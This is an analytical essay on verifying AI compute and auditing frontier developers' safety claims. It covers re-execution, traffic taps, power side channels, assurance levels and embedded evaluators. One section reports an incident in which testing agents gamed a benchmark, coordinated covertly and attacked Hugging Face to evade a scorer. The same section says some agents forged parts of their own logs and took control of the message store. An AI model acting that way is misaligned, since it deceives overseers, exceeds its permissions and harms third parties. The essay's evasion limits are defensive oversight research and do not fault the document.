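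The formula assumes that the records are complete. A job that left no record can't turn up in the sample, however large the sample is. Cankaya's scheme therefore depends on taps that capture all traffic, and it includes other checks on the chips themselves. In one, the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it, to confirm that there is no room left for anything else. This would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for its disks, and engineers have only begun to test it. Checks at declared sites also don't cover undeclared data centres.

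The choice also has to be random and unpredictable to the prover. If the verifier always checked the busiest hours, for example, the 95% figure would apply only to those hours.

The test has to be reliable too. If re-execution detected a false record only half the time, the chance of catching a 1% violation with 300 checks would drop from 95% to 78%. False alarms are just as damaging. If one honest record in a thousand failed by accident, an honest prover would be wrongly accused in 26% of audits of 300 records.

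Even a perfect audit of sampled records only puts an upper limit on the share of all records that are false. It would almost certainly miss one dangerous job among a billion harmless ones. Sampling is therefore much better for detecting that a developer has secretly diverted a substantial part of its chips to training than for ruling out a single forbidden use.

### Why a repeated computation may not match

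Re-execution is complicated because an AI chip often seems to give different results for the same job, due to rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then does the same after adding the other 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but they split large sums into parts and add the parts in different orders. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests the chip is processing together (the batch size).

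These tiny differences can eventually change a word in the model's answer. A verifier that repeats the job under slightly different conditions therefore has to accept an approximate match. This gives a dishonest prover an excuse for mismatches and some room to misreport what its chips did. Statistical tests can limit this misreporting but can't rule it out.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that most of this apparent randomness is predictable. The tests used rented Nvidia chips and unmodified versions of two common programs for running models, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers. When the chip type, software, number format, batch size and division of work between chips stayed the same, repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit, even on different physical chips of the same type. The number of requests in a batch affected the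 results, but the content of the other requests did not.

The exceptions came from software routines that add up partial results in whatever order they finish. In these tests, the exceptions occurred only in certain routines for compressed models, and switching to a different routine solved the problem for one such model.

A prover would therefore have to record the type of chip, the exact model, how it divided the work between chips, the software versions and the batch size. Only the batch size changes while the model runs, so the record needs one whole number for each step. Developers could instead use software whose results don't depend on the batch size. An earlier version of this approach slowed inference by about 20%, though the Chinese company DeepSeek claims to have made the slowdown very small in its V4 models.

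Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors (CPUs) and imitates how Nvidia's chips round numbers, so that a verifier wouldn't need the same AI chips as the prover. It reproduced the calculations of Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. For one of the model's two main kinds of building block, the program's results exactly matched those of four types of Nvidia chip. For the other, the more complicated attention block, all 71 million intermediate values matched in a test with 4,000 tokens.

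Checking appears to require little hardware. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, Cankaya considers a daily sample of 3,200 exchanges averaging 6,000 tokens. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, re-running them takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 3,200 × 6,000 FLOP, or about 3.8 × 10¹⁸. Three high-end CPUs could do that in a day. A larger sample with much longer exchanges would require about 275. Imitating the rounding makes the work at least ten times slower, so a more realistic range is 30 to 2,750 CPUs. The upper end is well above the "tens to hundreds" in the paper's main text, but still small compared with a cluster of 100,000 AI chips.

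According to the sampling formula, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching a prover that misreports 0.1% of its records. But the 3,200 exchanges checked come from only 50 batches, so the real chance is lower if false records tend to occur in the same batch.

The program has not yet reproduced models with the "mixture-of-experts" design, which most leading models use, though Cankaya expects it can be extended to them without new kinds of arithmetic. It also covers only inference. Training often uses routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Predictable alternatives exist, but nobody has yet shown in the same way that an outsider can reproduce a training run bit for bit. A verifier could therefore come closer to confirming that a cluster served customers than to confirming what a declared training run involved.

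### Recording all the traffic

Cankaya's scheme depends on a tap that neither side can misuse. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes such a device in detail, called a "Secure Gateway Device". It would sit on every connection between a data centre and the outside world, at a point where the traffic is normally unencrypted.

Besides hashing the contents of the traffic, the device removes places where someone could hide a message. Some of the technical labels on data packets can take almost any value, so the device overwrites these with random numbers. The prover and verifier both contribute to each number, and each commits to its contribution before seeing the other's, so neither can control the result. The device also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing conveys as little as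 possible.

No one has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. They argue that speed isn't a fundamental obstacle, because existing equipment already does the separate tasks fast enough. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, with parts costing less than the team's time. The demonstration could be as small as one server running a model, one gateway and one server for the checks.

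The device records what enters and leaves a data centre, not what happens inside. It can't directly stop an undeclared job, but it makes the results harder to get out unnoticed. How much harder depends on how exactly the verifier can reproduce the model's answers by re-execution. If the verifier has to tolerate small differences, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could in the worst case still send out about 40 megabits of hidden information a second. They regard this as by far the largest remaining gap, and exact re-execution would close much of it. The prover would also have to store all the traffic for as long as the verifier may ask for it, though Cankaya and colleagues consider the cost negligible for a modern data centre.

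### What power measurements can show

Chips use electricity for every operation, and a verifier can measure their power use from outside without reading any of the data. The operator controls the software that reports a chip's activity but not a meter owned by the verifier. Researchers have tried to use power measurements to find out how much work a chip did, what kind of work it was and whether it matched what the operator declared.

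Power turns out to be a poor measure of the amount. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy an Nvidia A100 chip used per operation and found that it varied by a factor of about 25, mainly with the number format. The same reading can therefore come from a little expensive work or a lot of cheap work. They calculate the most hidden work that a reading can't exclude, assuming that the verifier has already confirmed by other means that the declared work took place:

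hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty about the energy of declared work + uncertainty about idle power and other overhead) ÷ energy per hidden operation

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, this limited it to 116% of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. The limit can exceed 100% because chips run faster in some formats than in others. This is a cautious upper bound, but a schedule that Kimpson and colleagues constructed could hide 41%.

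The limit fell to 5.9% when the verifier could also rerun the declared work under the observed conditions and impose several restrictions. That is a great improvement, but 5.9% of a large cluster is still a lot of compute. If the cluster had 100,000 chips that could each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, 5.9% of its capacity would come to 10²⁵ operations in about 20 days. Kimpson and colleagues tested single chips and used Nvidia's built-in energy counter rather than an external meter, so the figure for a real cluster could be quite different.

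Power measurements are more useful for recognising the kind of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of program. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%, and tested each disguise on a classifier that had been trained with examples of the other three. It recognised at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48% to 88% under the fourth, which an additional rule raised to at least 98%.

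*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports similar results using the chips' own activity reports. Its method reached 98% accuracy on nine types of chip, but only 43% against the most difficult disguise. The method needs no extra equipment, but the operator's software reads out the reports, so the verifier would need some protection against false ones.

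*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that learns what the declared work looks like, rather than what forbidden training looks like, and flags anything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from a single H200 running a small model with 168 million parameters. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating answers and standing idle. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it found all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds.

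The monitor raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. The test included so little inference that the true rate during inference could be as high as six false alarms an hour. Even at one every 8.8 hours, a large site would have too many, because 10,000 chips with separate monitors would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. An alarm also shows only that the chip ran something undeclared, which could be a harmless program.

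The detector's accuracy depends on the recording it learns from. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the detector raised an alarm almost whenever the chip was idle, so a verifier would notice the mistake. But when the recording contained undeclared training, the detector could later miss training without any sign of a fault. Verifiers would therefore have to supervise the recording, spread it over several days and regularly test the detector with known examples of training, including some that closely resemble the declared work. Kimpson didn't test the detector against an operator who adapts to it, or on a developer with hundreds of different declared workloads.

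The approach has a clear advantage over a classifier trained elsewhere. When Kimpson tested one of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on the new recordings, it misclassified all ordinary prompt processing as training. A classifier that a verifier trained in its own laboratory might fail the same way on a real developer's chips.

All of these measurements come from individual chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for training in the power use of an entire data centre, which would require far fewer meters. The detector found training hidden among declared inference in simulated data rather than in measurements from a real site.

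### Sealed chips and zero-knowledge proofs

Two well-known methods avoid re-executing jobs in a guarded room. One is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that can prove which program it ran while hiding the data. The chip signs a statement about the program with a secret key, and the verifier checks the signature. This should require little extra computation, since nobody has to repeat the work. But the verifier can rely on the statement only if the chip's design and the factory that made it are trustworthy and the key stays secret.

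A regulator and a developer in the same country may both trust the chip maker. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to, because they would have to believe that a commercial company could resist both its own government and foreign ones.

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that lets a verifier check that a computation was done correctly without seeing its secret inputs. A prover that had committed to a model, a question and an answer could show that the model produced the answer from the question without revealing any of the three. The verifier's devices wouldn't have to handle the prover's secrets, and neither side would have to trust the chip that produced the proof. The taps would still be necessary, because a valid proof about one job doesn't show that the chips did no others.

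The obstacle is how long the proofs take. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At 40% utilisation, the same chip could run the pass itself in about 0.4 seconds, so the proof took nearly 2,000 times as long.

Sampling makes even this practical. Cankaya imagines 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day, with 100 more chips producing about 11,000 proofs. If all the proofs are valid, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules, which could still be almost 5 million a day. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as much computation, assuming the computation needed keeps growing as slowly as it did for much smaller models.

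Zero-knowledge proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so the proven answer can differ slightly from the one the customer received. Imitating the chip's rounding inside the proof might solve this, but it would require even more computation, and no one has yet made it work. Most current proof systems also reveal the model's general structure, which a developer may want to keep secret.

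| Method | Cost | Maturity | Trust in the chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic taps and re-execution | The target is below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1% | Designs and simulations; exact re-execution works in the laboratory for inference | Each side needs simple devices of its own that it trusts, but no chip that both trust |
| Current probes | Equipment for each chip, and access to the site | Laboratory tests on one chip at a time | None in the maker of the monitored chip; the verifier relies on its own probe |
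| Trusted execution environments | Probably low to run, but owners may have to replace insecure chips | Early versions exist, with the security problems that Baker and colleagues describe | High |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Nearly 2,000 times the original computation for each job checked | Work for models of 13 billion parameters, but don't reproduce the chips' exact rounding | None for the proof itself |

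Trusted execution environments look most practical where both sides accept the chip maker, while taps and re-execution suit rivals that don't. Cankaya says zero-knowledge proofs could replace the auditing room once they need less computation and become more exact.

### How far off a working system is

Some of the components are already used daily for other purposes. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its trading traffic, and about 100 American telecoms providers have taps for lawful surveillance. These systems show that taps can handle heavy traffic, but not that they can withstand attacks from both the data centre's owner and the inspector, because in these cases one side controls the equipment and the other isn't trying to defeat it.

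The systems designed specifically to verify AI workloads are at an earlier stage. The rounding program and the current detectors have worked in laboratory tests, the traffic gateway exists as a design and a simulation, and Cankaya's complete scheme is a draft. Nobody has yet tested all the parts together against a skilled opponent.

Estimates of the remaining time and cost differ mainly because they are for different things. A small team could build a demonstration gateway in a few months, but governments could not rely on it. Cankaya wants the finished equipment to be ready for installation within weeks or months and to cost less than a tenth as much as the chips it monitors, but these are design goals, not forecasts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's most hopeful experts mentioned tens of millions of dollars for checks built into hardware, while Harack and colleagues estimate five years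 for a full system between states. Much of the extra time would probably be spent convincing two hostile governments that the equipment is secure, which takes longer than building it.

Cankaya's research programme starts with the parts that engineers could build now, above all a traffic filter hardwired into a simple chip, with no software to attack. It also includes memory checks, AI inspectors and zero-knowledge proofs that need less computation. Amodo Design, an engineering company that lent the H200 chips for both studies of supply current, is already working on taps and memory checks. Cankaya and colleagues want specialists in computer and physical security to attack the designs before anyone relies on them. For an agreement on pacing, exact re-execution of training should be a high priority, because such an agreement would probably allow some training and forbid the rest, and a verifier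 would have to tell which kind had taken place.

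## Checking claims about safety practices

A complete record of what a developer's chips computed could show that the developer ran a safety test, but not whether the test was any good. To check the claim "we tested this model and it is adequately safeguarded", an auditor needs measurements, but also documents, conversations with staff and a good deal of judgement.

### Why a FLOP count is easier

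Whether safeguards are adequate depends on which harms the developer considered and how much risk it was willing to accept, whereas a FLOP count has one right answer once two parties agree on which work to include. In practice, an auditor compares the safeguards with a written standard, usually the developer's own safety framework, which is its published rules on which tests and safeguards apply as its models grow more capable.

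A test can also miss an ability the model has. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 1 of every 200 attempts. There is a 78% chance that all 50 attempts in a test would fail, and the developer could then truthfully report that it had found nothing. A 95% chance of at least one success would require about 600 attempts. Real tests are harder to interpret because the success rate also depends on how skilfully the testers prompt the model and which tools they give it. The model may also behave differently during a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to joint work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of being evaluated affected their behaviour.

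The FLOP total of a finished training run doesn't change, but developers constantly adjust their models and the software around them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The paper details what would be required for the outside audits proposed in the 2020 report on verifiable claims, which Brundage also led.

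### Five narrower claims

An auditor can make progress by splitting the developer's claim into five parts: it tested the right model, it ran the tests as described, its safeguards work, it followed its safety framework when deciding to release the model, and it takes the same care with models that only its own staff use.

To confirm that the developer tested the right model, the auditor can compare a hash of the tested model's file with a hash of the file used to serve customers. The auditor has to compute both hashes or watch someone do it, since a developer could otherwise hand over the same hash twice. Brundage and colleagues also suggest statistical signatures, which identify a model by patterns in its output. But the same model can behave very differently under different safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, was already publicly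 available. For an internal test of the model's hacking skills, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block hacking requests. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the classifiers would likely have blocked many of the actions in the attack. An audit of the public product would have described a safer system than the one OpenAI was running internally.

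The auditor can check that the tests took place by reading the logs and rerunning a sample of the tests. The auditor also needs a list of every test, including unreported ones, to find out whether the developer left out bad results. Records of how the developer allocated its compute can help identify missing tests, because a long test uses chips even if nobody reports the results. Rerunning a badly designed test will only reproduce its misleading result, so auditors also need to be free to design their own.

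An auditor tests safeguards by attacking them. If it can switch them on and off, it can tell what the model would do without them and what they prevent. It could also send requests without warning through ordinary customer accounts, so that the developer can't prepare a special version for the audit. These attacks can prove that a safeguard is weak, but even if they all fail, a more skilful attacker might still succeed.

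To check whether a release followed the safety framework, an auditor relies mostly on documents, comparing release checklists, records of warnings passed up to managers and the final decision with the framework's rules. The auditor also interviews people in several teams about how such decisions are made in practice. But staff could have written the records to justify a decision that managers had already made. A developer can also comply fully with a framework that is itself weak.

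Claims about internal use are the hardest to check, because an auditor can't test a model it doesn't know about. The auditor needs a list of all models, logs of what the company's own AI agents did, and free access to staff. The compute checks from the previous sections help, since a large amount of unexplained compute could have been used for an undisclosed model. They would be much less useful for finding a new and risky use of a model the developer had already declared.

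### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. A high level doesn't mean that the developer is safe, because an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
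| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one model, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, compute and decision records, interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
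| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs, if compute accounting is good enough | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden jobs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

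Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A company that lies has a good chance of passing at either level, because the auditor assumes that nobody is deceiving it. These levels may be enough for a customer checking whether a supplier is careless, but not for a rival who suspects that the developer is secretly breaking a pacing agreement. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party wouldn't rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high, and describe AAL-4 as "treaty-grade".

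The two higher levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, did not yet exist when the paper appeared in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon, but called both dates uncertain. AAL-4 needs hardware checks that are still at the laboratory stage, so late 2027 looks optimistic. That date is also much sooner than Harack and colleagues' five-year estimate, although Harack contributed to both papers.

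The costs are also loose estimates, and the contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get more work if developers accepted the proposal. The levels are still just as useful for comparing audits, but this is a reason for someone else to check whether audits at each level catch what the table lists for that level, for example by planting known faults and counting how many the auditors find.

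### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows what outsiders can learn from a cooperative developer in a short time. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) try to break into programs through a specified weakness. An agent that succeeds gets a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40% of the programs couldn't be broken into in the intended way.

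Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but they found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way. Within hours they worked out how to generate any flag, but they believed the automatic scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They organised large projects to fool the scorer, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the transcript check they were trying to evade. About 95% of the attackers were copies of the unreleased research prototype, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

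Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the investigation on OpenAI's premises. They originally had two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data, which brought the total to six days. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and received agents' unedited reasoning, which developers rarely show to outsiders. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000, which is as much as Brundage and colleagues expect a whole AAL-1 audit to cost.

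Without the second and third visits, METR would have had to base its conclusions on transcripts picked by OpenAI, the company under investigation. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To test whether this set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor can use the same check whenever one set of records should account for another.

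In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also faked part of the record to make it look as if they had run a different command. The forgeries METR found were all small and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out better ones. OpenAI reported that agents later gained administrator rights over the system that stored the messages, before anyone copied the messages for METR. Audit logs for AI agents therefore have to be secure against the agents as well as the company. Cryptographic commitments would help if another system stored them immediately, out of the agents' reach.

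The three investigators had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It overlooked data, reported differences between datasets that didn't exist, and was often biased toward the agent it was reviewing. The investigators checked what they could, but acknowledge that errors probably remain and that they might not have noticed if the model had lied.

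OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. It chose the dates the investigation covered and excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a recurrence. It could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report contained over 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them into the public version. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

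The investigation established quite convincingly what the agents did, but not why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do it. METR had said in July that a full investigation should also trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the planned remedies would work. It acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. The August report did not show that OpenAI's new safeguards were adequate.

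### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised outside evaluators continuing access. Anthropic's arrangement is more extensive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers and office space. METR is in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators answer narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons.

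Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI too, but the agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower. The table compares two of them with METR's position at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
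| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | A handful of models, including at least one internal model; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions; anything learned from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence | OpenAI can request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
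| Right to disclose limits | METR can publicly question redactions | Apollo can explain how the limits affect its conclusions | Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction given that one such model carried out most of an earlier attack. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the research teams will see them, but the public and OpenAI's competitors will not.

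METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work than an independent audit. He welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, makes a similar criticism in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). It cites a footnote in which OpenAI admits that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed.

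Access to internal messages and employees would be especially useful for finding problems that nobody had thought to ask about. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) gives both sides and adds that if an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. An unlisted employee who fears the company's reaction therefore has no confidential way to speak to Apollo.

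Periodic reviews can also cover internal models, and they don't require an embedded team. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company shared its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. It also wrote one public report, after the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. Because METR plans to repeat the exercise at intervals, a company can't avoid scrutiny by delaying a release, though it can decline to take part.

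### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors depend on employees who will talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about whether staff could do so safely. On 1 October 2026, the company confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

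The researchers disputed this. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that the company had told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post. Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing its intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

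OpenAI responded on 9 October that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three researchers had described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and remained committed to outside assessors. The full statement, in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), doesn't specify what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, and their accounts rest largely on private conversations, so an outsider can't determine who is right.

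The dismissals could make audits less informative in either case, because employees who don't know where the line was can most easily protect themselves by saying little to auditors. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the affair to pull back from METR. That did not happen, since METR was among the assessors in November, but he then described Altman's promise as "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Clear written rules on what staff may tell an auditor would protect employees and trade secrets better than leaving each conversation to the employee's judgement. METR proposed in October that developers also allow private interviews. Without them, even good rules may not produce frank answers.

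### What the law requires

Most of these audits are voluntary. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, includes a promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but nobody can enforce it in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its pilot as support for the accord. Anthropic connects its arrangement with METR to the same promise, yet the two companies grant very different access, which shows how much freedom the accord leaves.

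Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market. If these are insufficient, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026, and the Commission made requests that same month.

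American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, to report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing it. It doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a published framework, and it requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

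| Arrangement | Binding on developers? | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | The Commission and any experts it appoints, subject to confidentiality rules |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | The public sees frameworks and release reports; the state sees incident reports and summaries of internal risks |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | The public sees frameworks; a state office sees incident reports |
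| White House accord | No | Depends on each company's agreement with its auditor |
| Embedded evaluators | Only through contracts that the developer negotiates | The evaluator and developer; the public after redactions |

Two California bills dealt with the auditors themselves. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules on their conflicts of interest. Neither bill, in those versions, required developers to be audited, so a register could keep out the worst auditors but would not help if a developer never hired one.

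Regulators see less of internal models than of released ones. The EU's rules mainly apply once a model is on the market, and the AI Act's preamble largely exempts models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exemption covers a research prototype like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries, every three months by default, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But developers make the assessments and write the summaries themselves, so the office can't tell from the summaries whether the assessments are right.

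California can also obtain evidence through the courts, which can order a company to hand over internal documents that no auditor would receive in a voluntary audit. In November the state sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Such documents may help establish responsibility, but a lawsuit usually comes too late to stop the release of an unsafe model.

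### Who chooses and who pays

METR and Transluce refuse payment for their assessments at OpenAI, which removes the most obvious reason for leniency. METR can afford to do this because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that staff wait before moving between auditors and developers. For AAL-3, they would require someone other than the developer to pay the auditor.

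An auditor who works for free still depends on the developer's goodwill and may lose access by being harsh. To its credit, METR admits that while editing its August report, it knew developers might stop inviting outsiders if the experience was unpleasant, and that this affected some of its decisions. It still stands by its conclusions. A developer with several evaluators to choose from can also give the most access to the one it finds easiest to work with.

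An auditor's right to publish offers some protection, because a developer gains less from hiding a finding if the auditor can say that something important is missing. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its Opus 4.6 model might commit sabotage, it read the unredacted version and assessed the redactions, including their scope and Anthropic's reasons for them. Readers therefore did not have to rely only on Anthropic's word that the missing passages were harmless. But they still couldn't judge the passages themselves, and an auditor can't object to redactions in a document it never received.

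A government could instead pay private regulators and reward them for being careful. *Vigilant Incentives Help Regulatory Markets Improve AI Safety* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a game-theory model to compare two ways to pay them. Under a bounty, a regulator earns money only when it catches unsafe behaviour. Under a "vigilant incentive", it earns its fee unless the government finds that it missed something it should have caught.

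The difference matters because developers can learn how careful each regulator is. Suppose the payment is $5 million, and developers comply under a careful regulator but commit violations under a careless one, which catches them one time in five. Under the bounty, the careful regulator earns nothing because there are no violations to catch, while the careless one earns $1 million on average. Under the vigilant incentive, the careful regulator earns the full $5 million, and the careless one still averages $1 million if the government later discovers every violation it missed. Careful inspection is then worthwhile for the regulator if it costs less than $4 million extra.

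This result comes from a model whose weak point is the assumption that the government will discover what the regulator missed. To do that, the government would need its own spot checks, whistleblowers or a second auditor. Otherwise it might learn of a missed danger only through a disaster. The payment scheme by itself also doesn't stop developers from picking their regulator, and if they still can, those with something to hide will look for a careless one that is willing to risk its fee. A government that wants vigilant regulators should therefore assign them as well as pay them, and give them a legal right to enter so that developers can't deny them access over a critical report.

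## What an inquiry or inspection tells competitors

When a regulator questions a developer, competitors don't see the answers, but they may hear about the inquiry, meet someone who worked on it, find out some of the questions or read a published report. They can learn something about the developer this way, though in the 2026 cases they mostly learned about the regulators.

### What the bare news is worth

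Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is close to a dangerous capability, such as a model that can break into well-defended networks. The rival also thinks there is a 60% chance that the regulator would open an inquiry if the developer were close, and a 10% chance if it were not. These numbers are illustrative.

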